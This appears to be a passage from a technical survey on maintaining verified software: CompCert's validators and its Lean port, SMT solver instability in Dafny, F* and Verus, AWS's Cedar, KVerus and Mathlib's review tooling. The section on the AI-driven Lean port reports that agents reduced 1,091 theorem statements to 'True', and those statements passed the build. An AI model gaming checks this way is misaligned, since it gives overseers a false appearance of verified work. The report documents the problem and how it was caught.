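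Dividing the compiler into passes doesn't help with changes to Rocq either, since an upgrade can break any proof file. In January 2013 the project released versions 1.12 and 1.12.1, which were functionally identical but worked with different versions of Rocq (then called Coq). Most releases since then have added support for a newer version of Rocq, and 3.17 added Rocq 9.1 in February 2026. The project hasn't published how much effort this work takes.

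### Checking the answer instead of the program

For some passes, CompCert's developers prove a checker correct and run it on every result, instead of proving the translating program correct. Leroy calls such a checker a verified validator, and register allocation is his main example.

Register allocation decides where to keep each value in a program. RTL has unlimited registers but a processor may have 32 or fewer. Take three instructions:

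```
t1 = x + 1
t2 = y + 2
t3 = t1 * t2
```

The last instruction uses both `t1` and `t2`, so they can't share a register. But `t3` can reuse `t1`'s register if nothing later reads `t1`. The compiler works out which values conflict, then assigns each value a register or a place in memory so that no two conflicting values share a location. Finding a good assignment is a hard search problem, and the best methods for it are difficult to prove correct.

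In the 2009 compiler, an unverified program written in the language OCaml proposes the assignment. A small checker, written and proved correct in Rocq, then tests three conditions:

- Conflicting values have different locations.
- No value is in a hardware register with which it conflicts.
- Integers and floating-point numbers are in registers of the right type.

If the check passes, the compiler uses the assignment. In general, a verified validator comes with this theorem:

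$$\mathrm{Validate}(S, C) = \text{true} \;\Longrightarrow\; S \approx C$$

The theorem doesn't mention the program that produced $C$, so a developer can tune or replace that program without writing a new proof. CompCert 2.0 replaced the register allocator in 2013 with a different one, also based on validation. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directed AI agents to port CompCert to Lean, and the agents replaced the allocator again. The new allocator has 1,603 lines and no correctness proof, but the same validator, translated into Lean, checks its proposals.

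However, a rejected result stops compilation, so the user gets no executable. With the simple check from 2009, a rejection means that the allocator has a bug. A more general validator may also reject correct translations, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. Anyone who replaces the allocator therefore has to test it on many real programs to check that it rarely fails.

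The unverified program also has to behave like a mathematical function, always returning the same output for the same input. Rocq's logic assumes this, but an OCaml program may violate it. Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrate the danger with a function that returns a counter and increases it at each call. One can prove in Rocq that two calls return equal numbers, but when the program runs they never do. CompCert's allocator has a few global variables that might change its output from one call to the next. Monniaux and Boulmé thought this was unlikely to cause a wrong translation, but not obviously impossible.

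seL4's team uses the same general idea when it checks compiled code from GCC, a widely used unverified compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé quote the kernel's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, on why the team doesn't rely on CompCert instead. CompCert's proof is in a different logic, and nobody can be certain that the two projects give C the same meaning. AI coding agents face the same choice between proving and checking, and *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) found that the verified passes took several extra proof sessions.

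### What the changes cost

| Development | Lines | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Back end only, 2009 | about 37,000 of Rocq | about 2 person-years |
| Verified compiler, 2009 | 42,000 of Rocq | about 3 person-years |
| Version 3.17, passes for x86-64 processors, 2026 | 149,038 of Rocq | several dozen person-years (estimate) |
| Port of 3.17 to Lean, 2026 | 391,963 of Lean | about six weeks, one expert directing AI agents |

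The counts are only roughly comparable, since those from 2009 leave out comments and blank lines and the Lean count includes them. Proof alone, without the language definitions, made up 76% of the 42,000 lines in 2009. The inlining pass, which copies a function's body to the place that calls it, has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 of proof, according to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021). Inlining is a simple idea, but the proof has to account for merging two functions' memory areas into one.

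Wang and colleagues estimate that CompCert has taken several dozen person-years of work in total. Nobody has published how much of that went into new development and how much into keeping old proofs working. The seL4 team published the effort required for seven individual changes, but little comparable data exists for CompCert.

CompCert's 2009 back end generated code for PowerPC. Its developers ported it and its proof to a second processor, ARM, in about three weeks, and spent another three weeks separating the processor-specific files from the rest. About three quarters of the existing lines did not depend on the processor, and the port added 8,800 lines. Support for 32-bit x86, RISC-V and 64-bit ARM followed between 2010 and 2019, but CompCert's release history doesn't record how much work any of these ports took. Version 3.0 in 2017 was probably a larger change, because it allowed pointers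 to be either 32 or 64 bits wide, and pointers appear throughout the shared definitions.

Changing the final theorem can also take a lot of work. The original theorem assumed that CompCert compiles a whole program at once, but most C programs consist of many files that a linker joins later. An early extension, Compositional CompCert, required major changes to the proofs. Version 2.7 covers separately compiled files only if CompCert compiles them all, and this more modest goal let the developers reuse most of the existing simulation proofs.

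Koenig and Shao (2021), in *CompCertO*, described each compiled component by how it interacts with others. They write that a careful treatment of calling conventions made this possible "with minimal effort". *Fully Composable and Adequate Verified Compilation with Direct Refinements between Open Modules* (2023) built on their work with a different way of composing components. It reused some of CompCertO's passes unchanged but required new proofs for the optimising passes.

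Chamois CompCert is a fork (a separately developed copy) of CompCert that adds stronger optimisations, and its developers update it frequently to follow the official releases. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which adapts Chamois for control software in nuclear plants, warns that a new optimisation takes significant proof work and may require changes to CompCert's underlying models. One reason is that optimisations depend on an analysis of the program. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) explains that the simulation proof uses the facts this analysis finds, so developers must also prove that those facts hold at every step. Nobody has published a figure for how much work it takes to keep Chamois up to date with CompCert.

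### AI agents port and extend CompCert

To port CompCert to Lean with AI agents, Wang and colleagues divided the work into 166 units based on CompCert's dependencies. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most proofs for later. Once the statements were settled, many agents could write proofs at the same time, because each proof depended on other theorems' statements but not their proofs. The agents finished all 4,908 recorded proofs.

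This method makes the statements a single point of failure, because a wrong definition can spread into every unit that uses it. The first review found 1,091 theorem statements that the agents had reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove. All of them had passed the build. Reviewing and repairing the definitions took about 59% of the recorded language-model usage, compared with 27% for the main proof-writing phase.

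The reviews still missed a few errors. One theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two assumptions in translation. The agents discovered the omission when they tried to prove the theorem and instead constructed a counterexample, which Lean confirmed. They restored the assumptions and finished the proof.

No proof connects the Lean port to the Rocq original, so Wang and colleagues also compared the two compilers on test programs. At the higher optimisation level, the compilers produced identical RTL after each of nine stages for all 18,807 programs compared. This is strong evidence that the agents translated those passes faithfully. The comparison doesn't test the Lean versions of the theorem statements or of the semantics of C. The evidence for those is the agents' own reviews.

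Wang and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-6-astra 24 hours of working time to make the compiled programs run faster. In the Lean version, the model added three optimisation passes with correctness proofs. Two of them copy parts of a program to allow further optimisation. They share one proof that holds whichever parts are copied, so changing that choice later needs no new proof. The model altered 2,833 lines in a development of nearly 400,000 and left the final theorem and its assumptions unchanged. On 29 test programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert.

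Given the same time in the Rocq version, the model added no verified pass and reduced running time by 2.3%. It completed 40 full builds, versus 106 in Lean. Wang and colleagues ran only one such trial per model in each version, so the difference may not be due to Lean. The Lean result is better evidence for CompCert's design, because an AI system extended the compiler substantially by changing less than 1% of it. However, all of these changes added or adjusted passes, and none revised the memory model.

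### Bugs outside the proof

CompCert's theorem covers compilation from a syntax tree of the C program to a syntax tree of assembly code. Unverified programs help turn the C text into the first tree. Others expand certain operations into processor instructions, print the assembly code, and assemble and link it.

Around 2010, researchers tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. In CompCert 1.6 they found six bugs in the unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. One affected this function:

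```c
int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

The function should return 1, because -1 is less than both 0 and 1, but the compiled code returned 0. Another bug came from the definition of PowerPC assembly, which put no limit on the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so this bug did not silently produce wrong programs.

The researchers found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's proved passes. After about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. By then, Leroy's team had moved some of the faulty front-end work into the verified part. Two later runs, each of a million random programs, found no errors in versions 2.0 and 2.1.

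Bugs still turn up outside the proved passes. Monniaux and Boulmé describe one in the KVX version that printed the instruction "nand" as "and", and another in memory copying that produced wrong code on four types of processor. The release notes for CompCert 3.17 list a fix to how the front end handles `switch` statements.

The most worrying errors for a maintainer are in the specification of assembly code. Some operations use extra registers for temporary values, and the specification has to list every register they overwrite. Monniaux and Boulmé found that the lists had been wrong for three types of processor. The errors apparently never led to wrong code, because CompCert didn't keep anything important in the unlisted registers. On some processors, one of those registers held the address to which a function returns. A common optimisation avoids saving a copy of that address in functions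 that call no others. If a developer had added the optimisation for 64-bit ARM or RISC-V, every proof would have passed, but some compiled functions would have returned to the wrong place.

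## Dafny, F* and Verus, where proofs depend on an automatic solver

Dafny, F* and Verus need far less proof script than seL4 and CompCert, whose maintainers keep large collections of scripts and edit them when something changes. A developer writes a program together with its specification, and the tool passes most of the proof to an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas automatically. Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains the programming language Dafny, Microsoft Research maintains F*, and Verus checks programs written in Rust. All three normally use the solver Z3. The solver searches for a proof again each time somebody rechecks the program, and the search can fail after a change that doesn't logically affect the theorem.

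### From annotated code to a formula

In Dafny, the `double` function and its theorem from the first section look like this:

```dafny
function Double(n: nat): nat { n + n }

lemma DoubleEven(n: nat)
  ensures Double(n) % 2 == 0
{ }
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, and the empty braces are the whole proof. If a programmer redefines `Double(n)` as `2 * n`, the lemma still passes without edits. It also passes if the programmer redefines `Double(n)` as `0`, so the solver is no better than Lean's `omega` at detecting a wrong definition.

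To check a function or lemma, the tool writes a formula called a query. It collects axioms $\Lambda$, which describe the language and the other functions and lemmas that the code uses, and a goal $\theta$, which states that this piece of code meets its specification. The solver then looks for a way to make the axioms true and the goal false:

$$\Lambda \wedge \neg\theta$$

If the solver can show that no counterexample exists, the goal follows from the axioms and the code passes. For harder code, developers help the solver by adding loop invariants, intermediate assertions and calls to lemmas.

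Many of the axioms hold for every value of a variable, such as "for every n, Double(n) = n + n". The solver can't try every n, so each such axiom has a pattern, here `Double(n)`. When a term like `Double(k)` turns up in the search, the solver adds the instance `Double(k) = k + k`. The new instance may contain terms that match other axioms' patterns, which adds more instances. No algorithm can settle every formula of this kind, so solvers use rules of thumb to decide what to try next. Those choices can depend on the order of the axioms, the names of the variables or a random seed. One set of choices may lead to a proof within a second, while another produces useless instances until time runs out, a problem researchers call instability.

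### The Mariposa study

Complaints about instability go back to at least 2014. The developers of Komodo, a verified security program, called it "the most frustrating recurring problem". Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how common it was. Their tool takes a query and changes it in three ways that leave its meaning alone:

- Shuffling reorders the assertions in the formula, much as moving a function within a file would.
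- Renaming gives functions, types and variables new names throughout.
- Reseeding changes the solver's random seed.

For each kind of change, the tool tested 60 variants of every query with a limit of 60 seconds each. Let $r$ be the share of all possible variants that the solver can prove. A query is unsolvable if $r$ is below 5%, stable if it is at least 95%, and unstable in between. Sixty variants are enough because, if $r$ is just under 95%, the probability that the solver proves all 60 is only about $0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$. If a query's classification differed across the three kinds of change, it counted as unstable. The researchers made an exception for queries whose successful runs averaged 48 seconds or more, since those might have failed only because the limit was too short.

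They took 17,043 queries from six finished projects and ran more than three million variants. The table gives the results for Z3 4.12.1, released in January 2023.

| Project | Tool | Queries | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Dafny | 2,054 | 103 (5.0%) |
| Komodo, partial rewrite | Serval, which restricts the logic | 773 | 4 (0.5%) |
| VeriBetrKV, a storage system | Dafny | 5,325 | 155 (2.9%) |
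| VeriBetrKV, with different memory reasoning | modified Dafny | 5,600 | 175 (3.1%) |
| DICE*, a secure start-up protocol | F* | 1,536 | 12 (0.8%) |
| vWasm, a compiler that isolates programs | F* | 1,755 | 4 (0.2%) |

Overall, a little over 2.6% of queries were unstable. Even this small share matters, because a project needs all its proofs to pass. If each of Komodo's 103 unstable queries passed on nine variants in ten, independently of the others, a change that reordered each one would leave every proof working with probability $0.9^{103}$, or about one in 50,000. Most real changes would affect fewer queries, but the study probably understates the problem, because developers had fixed the worst cases before releasing these projects.

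Zhou and colleagues tested eight versions of Z3 released between 2015 and 2023, and all three Dafny projects became less stable on the later ones. Only 8 of Komodo's 103 unstable queries were also unstable on the version its developers had used. Across the six projects, 285 queries went from stable to unstable between versions 4.8.5 and 4.8.8. The researchers searched the 1,453 edits between those versions and traced 192 of the queries to two of them. Both were small changes to how Z3 orders the parts of an "or" statement. Z3's developers had found the same two edits independently and have since merged a fix, so these figures describe versions from early 2023 and earlier.

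Raising the time limit to 150 seconds left the share of unstable queries about the same in the two projects tested. Dafny and F* had checked for instability by changing only the random seed, a method that missed many cases. In Komodo, shuffling alone exposed 36.9% of the unstable queries, and reseeding alone exposed 3.9%.

vWasm shows that developers can prevent most instability by hand. Its authors switched off the solver's reasoning about nonlinear arithmetic, limited how far it unrolled recursive functions, and chose many of the patterns themselves. Few projects can afford that much work.

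### Causes and repairs

One cause of instability is that most of a query is irrelevant to its goal. After a successful proof, a solver can report which assertions it used. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) found that a typical query needed fewer than 4% of its assertions, and a typical query in DICE* needed only 0.06%. When they removed the rest, 78% of the unstable queries became stable.

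The tool Shake estimates which axioms a new proof will need, since nobody knows this in advance. It starts with the functions and constants in the goal, selects the axioms that mention any of them, then repeatedly adds the axioms connected to those already selected. This gives each axiom a distance from the goal, and Shake drops the distant ones. It stabilised 29.7% of the unstable queries on Z3 and 41.3% of a different sample on another solver, cvc5. The cut-off distance in these results was set using an earlier successful proof, which a maintainer usually has because the code passed before the change.

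Zhou, Shah and colleagues (*Cazamariposas*, 2025) looked for the cause of each failure by comparing a variant that passes with one that fails. They found two kinds of failure. Sometimes the solver stops within a second or so and returns "unknown", usually because it never produced an instance that the proof needs. More often it produces far too many instances and runs out of time. In the queries from the Mariposa study, the median failed search had about 4,600 instances when the solver returned "unknown" and 270,000 when it ran out of time.

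Their tool then supplies the missing instances or restricts the axiom that generates too many. It stabilised 431 of 615 unstable queries (70%), 375 of them by changing only one axiom or other quantified formula. The tool edits the solver's formula, so a developer still has to find the matching change in the source code.

Another approach is to rewrite every query into a standard form before solving it, so that names and order no longer matter. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) tried this. Zhou, Shah and colleagues report that the method cut instability by 20% on one project from the Mariposa study but raised it by 76% on another, and that instability rose by 4% overall.

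Verus projects have been more stable than the older Dafny ones. Zhou, Shah and colleagues found that 70 of 7,584 queries, about 1%, were unstable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) found none among 363 queries in IronKV and 5 among 1,472 in Splinter, both Verus projects. Difficult queries remain a problem, though. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, studied queries from other uses of solvers, such as bug-finding tools. Among model-checking queries on which Z3 or cvc5 had timed out, 29% were unstable on Z3, compared with 8% of randomly chosen ones.

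Researchers disagree about how far solver instability can be reduced. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that much of today's instability comes from engineering problems that developers can fix, rather than from a theoretical limit. The two small edits to Z3 support this view. But a perfect solver for these formulas is impossible, so some instability will probably remain. Work on solvers for program verification continues, for example with *Sundance* (2026).

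### What instability cost AWS

AWS's authorization engine decides which requests to AWS services to allow, and runs about a billion times a second. Over four years, AWS replaced the original Java engine with one written and verified in Dafny, which a custom compiler translates into Java. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) reports 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof, so a solver doesn't remove the need to write proofs for a system of this kind.

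As the project grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. In response, the team ran all verification on identical cloud machines and measured how much the solver's effort varied between random seeds. A report on each proposed change now shows this variation, and the team blocks changes that greatly increase it.

They also rewrote the most brittle proofs, writing out much of what they had left to the solver so that it had less to search for. Dafny lets a developer hide a function's definition from the solver by making the function opaque, then reveal it only in the proofs that need it. In the module that processes text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100. The solver's effort on the brittle parts of the code fell by a factor of about 100, and the number of brittle queries in the project fell from 41 to 4.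 A seed test misses some instability, so the true number may be higher.

Although the proofs were stable, the specification still had errors and gaps. Before launch, the team ran the new engine beside the old one on real requests and found seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification and none from the proofs or the tools. The final version agreed with the old engine on $10^{15}$ requests.

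### Cedar's move from Dafny to Lean

Another AWS project, Cedar, is an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. Its developers write a short formal model of each main component and prove theorems about the model. They then run the model and the production Rust code on millions of random inputs and check that the results agree. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers didn't verify the Rust code directly because Verus and similar tools couldn't yet handle enough of Rust and its standard library.

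Cedar's first models were in Dafny. *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (Cedar, 2023) explains why the team left it. Dafny proved simple properties automatically, for example that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule permitting it. But its solver was poorly suited to the difficult theorem about the validator, which checks rules for type errors before use. That theorem covers every possible rule. To make such proofs robust, the team would have had to write them in great detail anyway, and a proof assistant is built for that. In October 2023, while the project was still small, the team accepted the proposal to move to Lean. They retired the Dafny version in March 2024.

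AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* (2024) gives other reasons. Lean's small kernel lets the team use other people's proofs and tactics without trusting them, and Lean models run fast enough to test against the production code, at about 5 microseconds per test.

The main cost was writing proofs by hand. Some Dafny lemmas had empty proofs, and each needed at least a few commands in Lean. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, compared the two versions partway through the move:

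| Part | Dafny lines | Lean lines |
|---|---|---|
| General data types, such as sets | 0 (built in) | 738 |
| Model of the language | 1,687 | 936 |
| Model of the validator | 1,109 | 460 |
| Theorems about the language | 394 | 354 |

The Lean models were shorter, partly because the team simplified the validator during the move from Dafny. Checking took 62 seconds on average, compared with 115 in Dafny, but the Lean version did not yet include the hardest proof. That proof eventually took 4,686 lines and 18 person-days, while the Dafny proof for the earlier validator had about 2,000 lines.

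Lean also requires a proof that every recursive function eventually stops. The team had to build its own sets and maps to satisfy this rule. But while writing one of these proofs, the team found that the validator could run forever on certain inputs, a bug that random testing had missed.

AWS describes Lean proofs as quick to maintain once a developer knows the common tactics. None of these accounts includes the number of proofs that broke per change before and after the move, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The team has stayed with Lean, and *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes a Lean framework for building further verified analyses of Cedar rules.

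### KVerus and changing Rust repositories

An AI system that writes Verus proofs has to find the right lemmas in a large project and keep up with frequent changes to Verus. In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with the memory-management module of Asterinas, an operating-system kernel written in Rust. The module's verification code needed eight updates in six months to stay compatible with Verus.

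KVerus builds a graph of the project in which each function, type or lemma points to whatever it refers to. To prove a function, it follows these links up to three steps and gives the language model the code it reaches. It also looks for lemmas that could help but aren't yet referred to by the function. Project lemmas often have no comments, so a language model writes a short description of each from its formal statement. KVerus searches these descriptions for lemmas that fit the new goal.

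When Verus rejects a proof, KVerus classifies the error message and looks up the relevant part of the current Verus documentation. In one test, Verus reported that a subtraction might go below zero. KVerus retrieved the rule that a loop doesn't automatically inherit the conditions of the function around it, and the model added the missing condition to the loop invariant. The repair instructions forbid the model to change the specification or add assumptions. If the documentation doesn't cover a recent change to Verus yet, the developers can add a description by hand.

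Liu and colleagues tested KVerus with Claude Sonnet 4.0, a 2025 model. They removed the proofs of 359 functions and lemmas from three multi-file projects and left the shared lemmas in place. For comparison, they gave the same model the error messages and up to ten repair attempts, but none of KVerus's retrieved information.

| Project | Tasks | KVerus | Model with error messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
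| MathSpec-Bench, mathematics translated from Lean | 104 | 81 | 10 |
| Memory allocator | 89 | 50 | 1 |
| Asterinas memory management | 166 | 52 | 5 |

KVerus proved 51% of the tasks, and the baseline proved 4.5%. A task counted as proved if at least one of three runs succeeded. The baseline is weak, because current coding agents can search a repository themselves. Tests with parts of KVerus switched off are more informative. On the Asterinas module, its score fell from 52 to 10 without the code graph and to 7 without the lemma search. On the memory allocator, removing either made little difference, but removing the Verus documentation lowered the score from 50 to 2.

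Liu and colleagues tested KVerus and AutoVerus, an earlier system using the same model, on 313 single-file tasks with three Verus releases from 2025. A rule introduced between the March and August releases required developers to state why certain loops and functions terminate. AutoVerus, which relies on fixed examples, fell from 234 solved tasks on the March release to 178 on the August release. KVerus solved 254 and 251 on those releases, but only 217 on the one in between. Both systems wrote new proofs for each release, so the test measures how well they adapt to a new version of Verus. It doesn't measure how well they repair proofs that an update has broken, or whether their proofs are stable.

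The developers of Asterinas accepted KVerus's proofs of 23 previously unverified functions and lemmas. The proofs total 1,387 lines, about a fifth of the module's proof code, and a person had to tidy some of them first. KVerus also proved that 10 of 15 operations preserve the module's invariants. When the researchers examined the other five, they found mistakes in the specifications.

### Stored scripts compared with solver searches

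When a Lean or Isabelle script breaks, the proof assistant stops at a particular command and can display the goal there, so a maintainer knows where to start. A solver that times out gives no such starting point. In one Verus lemma that Zhou, Shah and colleagues studied, the cause was a function definition in an unrelated package. The lemma's file contained 6 functions and imported 27 packages, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect that definition.

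Solver proofs save work when the solver can find a new proof by itself after a change, as it can for many changes, such as redefining `Double(n)` as `2 * n`. For short proofs about ordinary code, this saving may well outweigh an occasional mysterious failure. That becomes less likely as a project grows, because there are more queries that could fail and more people whose changes could break someone else's proof.

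Lean's kernel checks any proof a tactic finds, whereas someone relying on a Dafny proof normally has to trust the solver and the program that writes its queries. In *The Making of Lean*, de Moura (2025) lists instability and opaqueness among the main problems of verification with Z3, and calls Lean proofs "maintainable, stable, and transparent". He helped create both Z3 and Lean and is now Lean's chief architect, so he knows the problems well but has an interest in favoring Lean.

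The two kinds of tool are also becoming more alike. AWS made its Dafny proofs more stable by spelling out more steps, and in 2025 Lean gained a tactic, `grind`, that uses search methods from SMT solvers. A Lean script that relies mostly on such a search could become sensitive to additions elsewhere in the library, much as a Dafny proof is.

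## How Mathlib's maintainers manage its growth

Mathlib constantly gains new lemmas, and any of them can break someone else's proof. Fewer than 30 maintainers, most of them academics with teaching and other duties, have to keep the library compiling while hundreds of people add to it. Baanen and colleagues describe the tools and rules the maintainers rely on, and report the measured effects of some.

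### Growth since 2017

Mathlib dates from July 2017, according to the *About* page of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean. It had 140,000 lines in 2020, about a million in mid-2023 and 2 million on 28 October 2025. Van Doorn (2025) announced the last figure in *2 million*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that he had heard over 300,000 of the lines were blank.

The table compares counts that Michael Rothgang of the University of Bonn gave in two talks, *Growing mathlib* in October 2025 and *Introduction to Mathlib* in August 2026.

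| | October 2025 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 230,000 | 285,000 | 24% |
| Definitions | 116,000 | 135,000 | 16% |
| Contributors | 650 | 770 | 18% |
| Reviewers, including maintainers | 53 | 60 | 13% |
| Maintainers | 26 | 28 | 8% |

Lean generates many of these theorems and definitions automatically, so people wrote fewer than the total. Even so, the number of theorems grew three times as fast as the number of maintainers, and only maintainers can accept contributions.

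In mid-2025, Mathlib had about 1,500 open contributions, meaning those not yet accepted or closed. By that September it had just under 2,000, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. Many were waiting for their authors, or for another change to be accepted first. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a roadmap from the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation launched in 2025 to support the library. According to the roadmap, the review backlog is about 300 contributions, the median wait is around two weeks, and review is the main limit on Mathlib's growth.

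### One library for all of mathematics

Rothgang explains that Mathlib is a single library because any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. If a number theorist and a geometer each wrote their own definition of a polynomial, neither could use the other's theorems without first proving that the definitions agree. Mathlib's contributors therefore share one definition and make it as general as they can. For example, Mathlib treats vector spaces as a special case of modules, whose scalars need not allow division, instead of defining them separately, so every theorem about modules also applies to vector spaces.

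Mathlib's definitions and theorems depend heavily on one another. In February 2026, Li and colleagues counted 308,129 declarations (mostly definitions and theorems) and 8.4 million dependency links between them, or about 27 links per declaration (*Technical Report*). Anyone who changes a basic definition has to repair whatever breaks across the library before the maintainers can accept the change.

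A change to ordered algebra shows what this involves. A commutative monoid is a set with an operation like multiplication of natural numbers. An ordered one also has a relation ≤ that the operation respects, so that $a \le b$ implies $ac \le bc$. Mathlib used to have one definition for the combination, and now has authors list the parts:

```lean
-- before
variable [OrderedCommMonoid M]

-- after
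variable [CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The names in square brackets are typeclasses, descriptions of structure that Lean looks up automatically when a lemma needs them. With $a$ kinds of algebraic structure and $o$ kinds of order, a library that defines every combination may need up to $a \times o$ combined classes. To check whether `M` was a commutative monoid, Lean searched the combined classes as well as the purely algebraic ones, and it could report failure only after trying them all. Listing the parts separately replaces one large search with several small ones, and a failure in any of them ends the whole attempt. Time spent on typeclass searches fell by 20%, and Mathlib compiled 6% faster.

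Every theorem that assumed an `OrderedCommMonoid` needed a new statement, and renaming the class was not enough because three assumptions had replaced one. Maintainers of projects outside Mathlib that used the old class had to make the same change, though they had no part in the decision.

### Deprecating old names

Most changes are easier to adapt to. For example, when contributors rename a lemma, they keep the old name as a deprecated alias, as Lean's developers did with `Nat.div_eq`.

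Mathlib's maintainers eventually delete deprecated names. In *How close are we to semi-automated Mathlib bumping?*, Tao (2025) asked about tools for upgrading, and Rothgang replied that deprecation warnings stay for at least six months. He advised upgrading by at most about three Lean versions at a time, which is about three months of releases and so well within that period. If the maintainers rename a lemma in March, a project that upgrades in June gets a warning containing the new name. A project that waits until the following March may get only an error about an unknown name, and its developers have to search for the lemma themselves.

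Renamed files need a different method because Lean reads a file's imports before it can run the code that issues deprecation warnings. A project that imports a missing file fails at once, so the maintainers keep a file under the old name that imports the new one and triggers a warning. If they have split a file in two, the warning lists both parts as replacements.

### Linters

A linter is a program that checks code against a project's rules. When Baanen and colleagues wrote, Mathlib had 26 linters that checked each command as its author typed it, and used 10 more such linters from other packages. Another 17 inspected finished definitions and theorems. Many linters enforce style, so reviewers don't have to argue about matters like indentation, but several are meant to make proofs less brittle.

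One Mathlib linter warns when a rigid tactic such as `rw` acts on the output of a flexible one such as `simp`. It makes an exception for tactics such as `ring`, whose output is more predictable. Another linter warns when a tactic leaves several goals and the author doesn't mark which commands belong to which goal. Marking them confines a later failure to one identifiable branch of the proof, whereas otherwise one extra or missing goal can make all the commands that follow run on the wrong goals.

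A few linters guard against theorems that the kernel would accept but whose statements mean something unintended. Lean lets authors declare assumptions that apply within a section of a file. If someone moves code to another file and loses the line that closes the section, those assumptions may extend to later theorems and change what they mean. A linter now flags unclosed sections. A prototype linter flags subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean defines `3 - 5` as 0, because an author may state and prove a theorem without realising that subtraction works this way.

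### Technical debt

Technical debt is the work left for later when somebody makes a quick fix that will have to be redone properly. In Mathlib, contributors mark such fixes with standard comments so that a script can count them. The script posts the totals to the community's chat site every week and comments on each new contribution to show how it would change the totals. Before deciding whether to accept a contribution, a reviewer can then see that it adds, say, three workarounds.

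Baanen and colleagues acknowledge that this system has a weakness, because people tend to work on the debt that the script counts. The script doesn't count poorly organised folders or unwritten policies, so the community keeps a separate discussion thread where anyone can list them.

### Cutting build time

A server measures the build after every accepted change, and a bot reports any measurement that changes by 5% or more. The largest gain that Baanen and colleagues report came from redesigning how Mathlib represents functions that preserve structure, such as maps between groups. When code uses one kind of object where another is required, Lean searches for a conversion. Under the old design, if no conversion existed, Lean searched every class of such functions and then much of algebra. Anne Baanen separated these classes, which made typeclass searches 33% faster and cut the instructions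 needed for a full build by 19%.

Another change rewrites typeclass instances into a standard form before Lean stores them, so that Lean has less to unfold when it compares two instances. The definition of a field, for example, has 19 components that contain data, and Lean may have to compare all of them. An early version of the change cut type-checking time by 5% and halved the compilation time of many files.

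Some of the speed-ups also make proofs easier to maintain. In Lean 3, authors often gave `simp` an explicit list of lemmas to make it run faster, then had to update the list when the library changed. Lean 4 finds the relevant lemmas much faster, so many proofs can use plain `simp`. Replacing general search tactics with narrower ones also speeds up many proofs.

These gains are useful, but a library's growth gradually offsets them. Baanen and colleagues have no comparable measurements for deprecation or linting. They write that they cannot measure the tools' effects precisely, and cite Mathlib's continued growth as a sign of the tools' value. That is weak evidence, because the library also grew quickly before it had many of them. Published figures for particular repairs, like those the seL4 team recorded in person-months, would be much more informative.

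### Sorting and reviewing contributions

Mathlib has always required a person to review each contribution, because the kernel can check that a proof is valid but not that a definition will be convenient for many later theorems. Review also teaches newcomers and spreads knowledge of the code.

A contribution first has to compile. Software labels it by subject and suggests a reviewer with the right expertise and spare capacity. An automatic comment lists any renamed lemmas, so the reviewer can check that the old names still work. Anyone may comment. If an official reviewer approves, the maintainers get a notification, and a maintainer makes the final decision. A bot then rebuilds the library with the change and adds the change only if everything passes. Official reviewers approved about a third of recently accepted contributions (1,659 of 4,986) before a maintainer did.

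The maintainers also built a dashboard, because the code-hosting site GitHub shows only when a contribution was last updated, and even a comment resets that date. One refactoring of topology had last been updated 11 days earlier but had spent a total of 75 days in review, with nobody assigned to it. The dashboard shows both numbers and lets the team sort contributions by total time in review.

Small contributions get through review faster. Rothgang advises regular contributors to aim for 100 to 200 lines, and the Lean community has an "easy" label for changes that a maintainer can approve at once. A change usually doesn't qualify if it exceeds 25 lines, alters an existing definition or theorem statement, or adds an unfamiliar kind of lemma to those that `simp` uses automatically. So even a two-line edit to a definition usually gets a full review, which makes sense because hundreds of proofs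 may depend on that definition.

### The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4

The largest repair in Mathlib's history was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4. Lean 4 is in practice a different language and can't run Lean 3 files, so the community had to translate the entire library rather than repair it piecemeal.

Preparation for porting Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 began in 2021. Mario Carneiro wrote a program called mathport to translate the code, and a small group rewrote the common tactics. In October and November 2022, a much larger group began working through the mathematical files and correcting the program's errors. They ported about a million lines in 10 months, at roughly a dozen files a day, and finished in July 2023. Baanen and colleagues don't report how much of the automatic translation compiled without changes, or how many hours people spent on the rest.

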